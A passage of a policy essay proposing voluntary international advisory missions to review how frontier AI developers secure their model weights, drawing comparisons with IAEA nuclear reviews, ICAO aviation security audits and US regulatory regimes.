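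The team does not look at the developer's training methods, because it can judge the protection of the weights without them.

### What do reviewers need to see?

The fullest guide to this problem is Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI companies, and Google supported the work. The study deals with outsiders who test privately held models, and it leaves out government regulators. It uses three levels of access:

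- **AL1, or black-box access.** The evaluator can put questions to the model and see its answers, with only basic documentation.
- **AL2, or grey-box access.** The evaluator also sees some of the model's inner workings, may be able to train it further, and receives more detailed documents.
- **AL3, or white-box access.** The evaluator has full access to the weights, the architecture and the training data, along with internal documents that include the security architecture.

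These levels suit people who study how a model behaves, but they group the wrong things together for a security mission. The team has to understand the security architecture, which comes with AL3, but it doesn't need the weights, which AL3 also includes, or even the ability to query the model. A mission agreement should therefore list the items the team may see rather than simply grant it a level.

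RUSI's matrix of risks is more helpful because it separates the kinds of access. Hurel and colleagues rate a risk as high if an attack would be much harder without that access, medium if the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and low if it contributes only indirectly. They describe the ratings as indicative. Four of the kinds of access they rate are shown here, with the risks that matter most to a mission:

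| Access to | Theft of the model | Accidental exposure | Stolen login details | Access that outlasts the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model internals, read only | High | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Model internals, with power to change them | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Test data and results | Not rated | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | High |

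A security team can do without the first two kinds of access, but it needs access to the infrastructure because the developer keeps the weights there. Hurel and colleagues warn that access to infrastructure is the hardest kind to detect and revoke. But both high ratings in that row depend on the visitor having a login. If one of the developer's engineers types while the visiting reviewer watches, the reviewer has no login details to steal and no account that someone could forget to close. The reviewer chooses on the spot which server and records to open, to keep the engineer from showing only the tidy parts of the system.

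### Sorting the evidence

The kinds of evidence open to a team differ in how much they give away and how much they prove.

| Evidence | What visitors learn | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, network plans, old test reports | The layout of the defences and their known weaknesses | A rule exists, and somebody approved it |
| Written answers and interviews | Who does sensitive work, and how | Staff know the rule and describe it consistently |
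| Observation | How a control works in practice | The control worked that day |
| Witnessed attack test | At least one route that a thief might try | Whether this attack succeeded, and how soon staff noticed |
| A copy of the weights | Everything a thief wants | Nothing about security |

AI companies are already familiar with the first two kinds. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. According to Sizov, under the newer arrangement Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

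Observation can contradict what documents and interviews suggest. Suppose the developer's policy requires two colleagues to approve every request to open the weights, and the engineers all confirm that this happens. A reviewer then asks to see last month's log and finds that most approvals came within ten seconds. The engineers are following the rule, but they are probably approving most requests without reading them.

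An attack test provides the strongest evidence and needs the most care. In this mission, the developer's usual contractors carry out the attack, perhaps with the best available AI model, while the visiting experts set the goal and watch. If the experts attacked the network themselves, they would know exactly what they had tried, but they would need tools, legal protection and detailed knowledge of the defences. Only reading the report of an old test would leave them dependent on the company's choice of target.

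A good goal for the test would be to move a dummy file out of the data centre. The file has the same size and protection as the real model weights but contains random numbers. The team notes whether the attackers can reach it, how much of it leaves the network, and how long the security staff take to react. The staff on duty should not know the date of the test.

Reviewers do not need a copy of the model's weights. They need to know who can access the file and what prevents it from leaving the developer's systems, and the weights themselves would not help answer either question. Giving copies to outsiders also risks a leak. According to Hurel and colleagues, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

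### Rules for visitors

A foreign reviewer might be collecting information for an intelligence service, or might be pressured to share it with one after going home. The mission therefore needs rules that limit what any reviewer can take away, however trustworthy they seem.

The two 2026 proposals contain most of the necessary rules. Hurel and colleagues recommend security screening for evaluators, logs of each session, rooms that no data can leave, and access that expires automatically. Vishwarupe and colleagues would forbid local copies and have reviewers read everything in a secure environment. On this mission, the experts read documents on the developer's machines in a room without phones. They write their notes there and leave them with the developer.

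Reviewers' own computers also need protection. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. Hurel and colleagues suggest assessing evaluators' security before giving them access, and the same check should apply to the institute that leads a mission. The institute's security matters less if it never holds sensitive information.

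Under these rules, the team can't take its notes home, so it has to finish its draft on site, and an expert who has second thoughts a week later can't check the evidence. This is one reason to leave three full days for writing.

### What would the findings look like?

The mission could use the three IPPAS categories of finding. The examples here are invented, like the mission:

- **Recommendation.** The developer should keep a single register of every copy of the weights, including backups and copies on suppliers' servers, and should search its storage for unlisted copies every month. The team found a copy on a test server that the register did not mention. The developer should delete it within seven days and have the monthly search running within 60.
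- **Suggestion.** The developer could move the staff who monitor outgoing data from the research department to the security department. At present, they may have to ask their own manager for permission to stop a transfer that the manager's team has started.
- **Good practice.** Every quarter, the security team challenges employees to get a dummy weight file out of the network unnoticed. Anyone who succeeds receives a bonus and helps to close the gap.

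The recommendation is about knowing where the copies of the weights are, a duty that any agreed standard would probably include. It also sets deadlines, which IPPAS definitions do not require. Without deadlines, a developer might treat an unlisted copy of the weights as no more urgent than a change to its organisation chart.

Because the government and the developer both invite the mission, the team writes its report in two chapters, and the developer decides whether the government sees the technical one. The government needs the findings on national rules and a list of the recommendations to the company. It has less need for the network plans, and if a developer feared its own government and knew officials would read the plans, it would hide them from the team.

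The public could get a short notice. METR followed a workable sequence in its pilot with four developers. It wrote a private report for each company, asked the companies to approve which non-public information it could disclose, and then wrote a public report. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a public statement of 200 to 500 words, with any caveats and the names of reviewers who had stepped aside. For this mission, the notice would give the dates, the team members, the kinds of sites they visited and any access they requested but did not receive.

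The team should write that last part without needing the host's approval. METR was similarly free to describe the redactions in its October assessment of Anthropic.

### How many people would it take?

Each of the eight experts needs about three weeks for preparation, the visit and the report, the same time the IAEA asks of its own experts, so one mission takes 24 person-weeks. Reviewing ten developers every year would take 240 person-weeks. If a full-time expert works 44 weeks a year, that would require between five and six full-time posts, plus the secretariat.

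That is a small number, and money should not be the main difficulty. METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. But six permanent employees could not cover all eight specialities. The programme would have 80 places on missions to fill each year, probably with people who have other jobs. If each expert joined two missions a year, it would need about 40 people, five for each speciality, plus spares to replace anyone a host refused.

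A mission also takes more work than the confidential reviews that Vishwarupe and colleagues have in mind, which they estimate at 40 to 60 hours per paper, shared among five to seven reviewers. At 40 hours a week, a mission's 24 person-weeks come to 960 hours, at least 16 times as much. Institutes that agreed to check a few papers a year would need more staff before they could lead missions.

### A faster cycle

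IPPAS is too slow for AI. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues cited GPT-5.2 as an example of a cutting-edge model. By 1 December, the British institute was reporting on what GPT-6.2 Astra could do to a company network. If a government had requested a mission in May and it had taken the nine to twelve months that the IAEA allows, the final report would have arrived between February and May 2027. A follow-up three to five years later would be in 2030 at the earliest.

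A security review goes out of date mainly because attackers get better tools and the developer moves its weights to new data centres and suppliers. A new model does not by itself make the review out of date, since the developer may guard it in the same way as earlier ones.

A reasonable target would be three months from invitation to final report, with a follow-up after one year. Choosing experts, agreeing on the scope and preparing documents take up much of the time before an IPPAS visit. The secretariat could save some of that time by keeping a list of experts who had already passed security checks and by using a standard agreement. The host could have two weeks to comment on the draft report instead of four. A shorter schedule would leave less time before the visit for the self-assessment that IPPAS hosts have found valuable, but a developer could do this before it sends the invitation.

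Some recommendations will take longer than a year to carry out. A developer can delete a stray copy in a day, but it may need several years to rebuild a data centre or obtain chips with better protection. The follow-up team would check that the longer work had started and that temporary measures were in place.

Follow-ups could also be smaller. Suppose each year five of the ten developers had a full mission and the other five had a follow-up by four experts, each working two weeks. The total would fall from 240 to 160 person-weeks, equivalent to fewer than four full-time posts.

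METR designed its pilot to review companies, not individual models, and to be repeated periodically regardless of when models are publicly released. Security missions should do the same, but a theft, a move to a new cloud supplier or a sharp improvement in attackers' tools should lead to an extra visit of a few days, limited to what has changed.

### Why would anyone invite a mission?

Brundage and colleagues argue that audits need meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them. An advisory mission has no penalties, so the host must expect to gain something. Four incentives seem plausible, though nobody has tried any of them with missions of this kind.

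Insurance is probably the weakest incentive for a developer to host a mission. An insurer could charge less for cover against cyberattacks if a developer had hosted a mission and acted on its advice, but few thefts of model weights are known, so insurers have little data for setting prices. A policy would also mainly cover the developer's own losses, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. The insurer would also want to read the mission's report, which the developer might want to keep confidential.

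Government contracts could have more influence. A defence ministry that buys AI services could require its suppliers to have hosted a mission in the previous 18 months. The ministry should not require a good result, because that would give developers a reason to hide problems from the team. But it would need to set a minimum scope, or a company could satisfy the rule by inviting experts to review a single well-secured building.

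Legal credit is more complicated. A regulator could count a mission as evidence that a developer takes proper care of its weights. The European code of practice already commits its signatories to give outside evaluators of their models "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as Hurel and colleagues note, so European officials are used to relying on outsiders. But a mission report also lists weaknesses the company knew about. If thieves later used one of them, people harmed by the stolen model might demand the report in court, so a cautious company lawyer would advise against inviting the team at all. The law could reduce this fear by protecting the report from use in lawsuits, while giving credit only to developers that fixed the problems on time.

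The most promising incentive is help that a company can't buy. After a nuclear mission, the IAEA can help a state describe its likely attackers or learn to test its defences. A government could offer a developer similar help, such as secret briefings on who is trying to steal its weights, background checks on staff in sensitive jobs, and test attacks by intelligence agencies. The mission's findings would help the government decide where to start, and nobody would have to publish them. This help would not appeal to a developer that regarded its own government as a likely thief.

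Governments would have their own reasons to invite a team. A country with large data centres but no leading developer could use a mission to persuade foreign companies that their weights would be safe there. The United States and China have less need to reassure foreign companies, and they have many experts of their own. Each might still want to know how well the other protects its models, since a criminal group could steal from either. Each could offer to host a mission if the other did the same.

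## What assurance can a review give when no one can enforce its findings?

If the United States and China both invited missions to their leading AI developers, each team would report to its host, and the other government would learn only what the host released. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the missions.

An international review can help the host improve its security, reassure other states, or prove that the host is keeping to an agreement. Advisory missions are well suited to helping the host, because the host needs experts who will tell it what is wrong, and nobody else has to read the report. Nuclear missions have at least led governments to change their rules.

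An advisory mission cannot prove compliance. If two governments agreed to protect their developers' weights at SL3, reviewers would need a fixed standard, the right to choose what they inspected, and permission to report a breach to the other government in order to verify compliance. A team that saw three of a developer's five data centres, at the developer's invitation, could not tell whether the country was complying with the agreement. The IAEA verifies states' non-proliferation commitments through safeguards, which rest on binding agreements.

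Reassuring other governments is the difficult part. They may not need proof, but they need information that they would be less likely to receive if security were poor. How much of this information a mission can provide depends on who invites it and what the public or other governments learn afterwards.

### What an outsider can learn from a visit

In an example with invented numbers, 300 of 1,000 developers protect their weights well and 700 do not. An outsider who knows only this should put the chance that any given developer is well protected at 30 per cent.

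Suppose 300 of 1,000 developers are well protected. They have less to fear from a review, so assume 80 per cent of them invite one, compared with 30 per cent of the others. The hosts are then 240 well-protected developers and 210 others. An outsider who knows only that a developer hosted a review should raise the estimated chance that it is well protected from 30 per cent to 53 per cent (240 out of 450). This increase comes entirely from which developers chose to invite a review, so it would be the same if the team had inspected nothing.

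Now suppose the team publishes a verdict on each host. The team sometimes errs, so it passes only 90 per cent of the strong hosts but also 20 per cent of the weak ones. Then 216 strong and 42 weak hosts pass, so a host that passes has an 84 per cent chance of being strong.

| What the outsider knows | Strong developers | Weak developers | Chance of being strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 700 | 30% |
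| No review took place | 60 | 490 | 11% |
| A review took place | 240 | 210 | 53% |
| The developer passed | 216 | 42 | 84% |
| The developer failed | 24 | 168 | 12.5% |

Disclosing that a site "passed" adds more to the estimate than the news of the visit did, without revealing anything about locks or networks to a thief. A very brief disclosure can therefore be useful. IPPAS teams do not pass or fail anyone, so the usual announcement of a nuclear mission leaves readers with an estimate of about 53 per cent.

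A verdict is less reliable if hosts can choose the scope of the review, because a weak developer will show the team its best-protected building. Suppose this raises the share of weak hosts that pass from 20 to 70 per cent. A pass would then mean a 60 per cent chance of good protection, little more than a reader could infer from knowing that a visit took place. If weak hosts passed as often as strong ones, the verdict would add no information.

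If every developer in the example invited a review, perhaps because governments required one from their suppliers, news of a visit would leave the estimate at 30 per cent. A published pass would raise it to 66 per cent, less than under the voluntary system, because weak developers would no longer be staying away. But reviewers could advise all 700 weak developers instead of 210. A government that made reviews compulsory but kept the results secret would help more developers while removing the little reassurance that a voluntary visit gives.

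### Safety reviews that governments publish

The IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) is much more open than IPPAS. It examines how a state regulates nuclear and radiation safety, which is mainly about preventing accidents. As with IPPAS, states choose whether to have a review and whether to act on its advice.

The main difference is what happens to the report. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018), the host controls distribution for the first 90 days, after which the agency publishes the report unless the host specifically asks it not to. Other countries can draw their own conclusions from such a request. The host may correct factual errors in the draft but may not reopen the agreed recommendations.

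Countries can publish their review reports quickly. A team reviewed Lithuania from 18 to 29 May 2026, and the country's nuclear safety regulator, VATESI, announced on 20 July that the report was public (*Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published*, 2026). The report made five recommendations and eight suggestions, and the regulator promised to send the government an action plan. Japan received its report on 6 May and had posted it by 13 May (Nuclear Regulation Authority, *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*, 2026). Hungary also plans to publish its report, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

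Use of the service extends beyond small countries and close allies, despite its stronger expectation of openness. China hosted a full review by a team that included American and Russian regulators, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China’s nuclear safety framework*.

A host state may choose a convenient scope for its mission. If it wants to leave out particular agencies or facilities, it should justify this, and the IAEA then calls the mission a limited-scope review. The label is a warning not to take a favourable report as a judgement on the whole system.

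Safety is easier to discuss in public than security, because publishing a weakness in accident prevention does not make an accident more likely, whereas publishing a gap in a fence might attract a thief. In an AI mission's report, the chapter on national rules would be much like a safety review, so it could become public by default after 90 days while the chapter on the developer's defences stayed confidential.

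### Aviation's compulsory security audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets rules for air travel, audits security as well as safety. Its security audits, which began in 2002, examine how each state protects airports and aircraft from attack. They are a closer comparison for reviews of model-weight security than nuclear safety reviews are, because an attacker could use what a security audit finds.

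According to ICAO's *USAP Principles*, all 193 member states must accept its security audits, under a memorandum that each signs with the organisation. But the same principles leave each state to decide whether and how to fix any deficiency.

Certified auditors ask every state standard questions, which makes the results comparable. According to ICAO's training slides, *USAP-CMA Activity Process* (2024), ICAO delivers its report within 60 days of the final debriefing, and the state then has 60 days to submit a plan to correct the problems. Each recommendation has a priority from low to very high. Adding such ratings to IPPAS reports would address one complaint about them.

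The full report is available only to the state and to the ICAO staff who need it. ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* explains that other members see two charts on a secure website. One shows how well the state oversees aviation security, and the other shows how far it complies with the international standards. The public sees neither chart, though a state can advertise a good result, as Oman did in CAA's *Oman Records Strong Performance in Aviation Security Compliance* (2025).

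ICAO has a faster procedure for what it calls a significant security concern. This means that the national authority is letting flights continue without effective basic controls, such as the screening of passengers or baggage, and that the risk is immediate. The procedure has six steps:

1. The auditors tell the state about the problem during the audit.
2. An ICAO committee decides whether to confirm it, within 15 days of the final debriefing.
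3. The state has up to 15 days to act.
4. If it does not, ICAO tells all other members that the concern exists, without giving details.
5. After three months, ICAO also discloses which area of security is affected.
6. A board chaired by the Secretary General follows the case and can refer the state to ICAO's governing council.

The short deadline appears to work. From 2022 to 2024, states dealt with 17 preliminary concerns before ICAO disclosed them, according to ICAO (2025). Disclosure seems less effective. ICAO identified ten significant concerns in those three years and recorded the resolution of four, and 24 cases in 11 states were still open at the end of 2024. Part of the difference is probably that some problems take longer to fix. A state can move guards to an unwatched gate in two weeks, but it may need years to train its first inspectors.

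The backlog has probably grown since then. ICAO's 28 security audits in 2025 led to eight new significant concerns, and ICAO counted three as resolved, according to its *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025*.

ICAO's compulsory aviation security audits also have limits. States asked to postpone about 30 per cent of the audits planned for 2022 to 2024, often too late for ICAO to arrange a visit to another country instead. More than twenty years after the audits began, average compliance with the standards was about 71 per cent.

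ICAO is more open about its safety audits than its security audits, which gives a rough test of whether publicity drives states away. In its paper, ICAO names the six states with unresolved serious safety concerns, including Russia, but not the 11 with security concerns. It also names states that have put off a safety audit in a twice-yearly bulletin. Yet over the three years, states postponed only 10 safety activities, compared with 97 completed, and 34 security activities, compared with 114 completed. The two programmes differ in other ways, and the totals include workshops and courses, so the comparison does not prove that naming states improves participation, but it is evidence against the idea that naming them must ruin it.

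### How voluntary standards fared in American industries

ICAO and the IAEA deal with governments. The best source of evidence about companies is a second RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). It compares the regimes the United States uses to get private firms to protect dangerous or sensitive things, including chemicals, power grids, health records and defence secrets. The study counts seven regimes, although its table lists eight.

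Electricity is the clearest example of how advice works without penalties. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people, the industry set up voluntary reliability measures under its own council. Some companies did not fully follow them. The council itself asked for legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. The voluntary standards took about forty years to become law, but they supplied the text that the government then enforced.

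Companies' assurances about their own security have proved unreliable when checked. The US health department at first relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to assess their own protection of patient data. When it audited a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own computer security until audits in 2019 found missing safeguards such as two-step login. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win work. Even an advisory mission would improve on a developer's unchecked statement, provided the team inspected the systems instead of simply accepting the paperwork.

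Mitch and colleagues also found that regulators punish companies less often than their legal powers suggest. Most give a company time to correct a problem under an agreed plan, and keep penalties for serious, repeated or wilful failures. Inspectors often explain how a general rule applies to a particular site. So helping a company and enforcing rules against it overlap more than it may seem, at least within one country.

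The study sets out four options for AI:

| Option | What makes developers comply | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Law, inspections, fines and possible suspension | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | The prospect of losing government business | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | The prospect of losing the certificate, with publicity | Medium to low | Low |
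| Self-regulation with government help | Market forces | Low | Low |

An advisory mission is closest to the last option, but it adds an outside team that examines the defences. It could also support any of the other three. The ratings are the researchers' judgements. Mitch and colleagues could not establish which existing regime produces the best security, because too little performance data is public, and they spoke to relatively few people at AI companies. Their study is good evidence that voluntary compliance is uneven, but weaker evidence about how much enforcement improves security.

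### The case for staying advisory

The usual argument for keeping a review advisory is that it encourages candour. A developer that expects a fine for every weakness has a reason to hide weaknesses, and a visiting team with two weeks and no search powers would miss many of them. This argument is fairly weak against national enforcement, since companies under the American regimes do work with inspectors who could punish them, because the inspectors seldom do. It is strong against international enforcement, because a developer would have far more reason to fear penalties that foreigners could trigger than those imposed by its own government under its own law.

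A gentler review should also attract more hosts, including those that most need help. In the worked example, if fear of a published verdict cut the share of weak developers that invite a review from 30 to 10 per cent, the assurance a pass gives outsiders would rise from 84 to 94 per cent, but reviewers would advise only 70 weak developers instead of 210. A critic could answer that compulsion brings in more weak hosts than leniency does. ICAO's audits apply to all 193 of its members, whereas IPPAS has reached about 64 countries in thirty years.

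The third argument is that an advisory mission can start while governments are still arguing over a treaty. The danger is that a government that has hosted a mission can put off binding rules by telling its critics that the matter is in hand. American electricity companies went without binding rules for decades. Their experience also supports starting early, though, because their voluntary rules gave Congress something to make compulsory. Governments could reduce the danger of delay by agreeing at the outset to decide after three years whether any part of the system should become binding.

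### The case against

Weak developers can decline to host a mission. In the example, 490 of the 700 weak developers are never reviewed, and a thief may choose to steal from those. Supporters of voluntary missions can reply that not hosting a review is evidence of weakness, since a developer that has not hosted one has only an 11 per cent chance of being strong. If eight of the world's ten or so leading developers had hosted a mission, everybody would notice the two that had refused. This pressure depends on a public list of hosts and on most developers taking part. If only three of the ten had hosted a mission, the other seven would face little pressure to explain why they had not.

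Customers can also mistake a visit for a certificate. The company's sales staff will want to mention the international experts, and few customers will ask which buildings the experts saw. Formal certificates have misled people too. Mitch and colleagues cite tests of the scanning tools used to check how securely shops and banks handle payment cards. Some tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious unresolved weaknesses received certificates. Sellafield had hosted a nuclear security mission before the failings that led to its prosecution.

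Fixed wording would help with this problem. Besides listing the sites and any refused requests, the public notice could include an expiry date and a statement that the mission did not certify the developer's security. The host would have to agree before the visit that the organisers could publicly correct any claim it made that went beyond the notice.

The last objection is that nobody can stop a host from ignoring an unfavorable report. This is nearly as true of aviation, where states keep the final decision and some serious concerns stay open for years. ICAO's advantage is that it follows up when a state submits no plan, first with a reminder and then with a referral to the board. An AI mission could adopt deadlines and reminders without any power to punish. These would probably work on a developer that was merely slow, but they would do little about one that had decided not to spend the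 money.

### Between advice and enforcement

Governments could add some of these features to a voluntary mission without turning it into an inspection. The easiest to add is a short public summary in a standard form, released automatically unless the host objects, as in the IAEA's safety reviews. For findings about the developer's own defences, the waiting period before release should start once the most serious problems are fixed, or after perhaps six months if they are not, so that the developer cannot delay release indefinitely.

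Pooling the findings would make it harder to keep AI developers anonymous than countries. The IAEA can describe common themes in its safety reports, such as the independence of regulators, without naming any country because it draws on reviews of many. If a report summarised weaknesses at ten AI developers, readers could soon identify them, especially if only one kept its weights in the kind of data centre the report described.

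A compulsory follow-up would cost more but achieve more. The developer would agree to the return visit when it invited the first one, so it could not quietly drop the matter. European law goes further for nuclear safety by requiring member states to invite an international review of their national system at least once every ten years, according to the European Parliament. Decisions about safety still stay with operators and national authorities. After a separate European review of ageing nuclear plants, all the regulators agreed to write action plans, and their joint group undertook to re-examine progress within three years, according to a Council of the EU document.

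The IAEA's safety teams normally return after two to four years. Dalton (2026) reports in *IAEA Praises Belgium's Commitment To Nuclear And Radiation Safety* that one went back to Belgium in March 2026 to check on its 2023 findings.

Confidential notice to other governments is the part of the aviation model that would work worst for AI. ICAO can tell its members that a state has a serious security problem because hardly any government wants to help hijackers. But some of the governments notified about an AI developer would employ the people most capable of stealing its model weights. Even if the notice gave no details, those governments would learn which developer to target first.

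The notice could go first to the developer's own government, which might be able to help. Other governments would hear only after the developer had made the repair or missed a long deadline. If it missed the deadline, they would be told only that. This arrangement gives them less reassurance than aviation authorities get. It also fails where the developer's own government is the likely thief, in which case only the developer should receive the finding.

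The remaining possibility is for foreign experts to advise and a national regulator with legal powers to decide which advice to make binding. Canada's new computer security rules arose partly this way, though they took ten years. In the strictest of RAND's four options, a new institute within the US Commerce Department would inspect developers, run its own test attacks, impose fines and suspend operations. A mission could review that institute as well as the companies.

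Under this arrangement, foreign reviewers have no part in penalties, which protects candour, and the host government can act on bad findings. But that government must be willing to discipline a company it may regard as a national asset. Enforcement also needs steady funding and lasting legal authority. The American health department's staff for investigating breaches of patient data shrank by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose. The legal authority for the chemical security programme expired in 2023, and the agency in charge can no longer enforce its standards. A foreign team could not reverse either change, but it could tell other governments that the enforcement they were counting on had weakened, if the host had agreed in advance to publish that part of the report.
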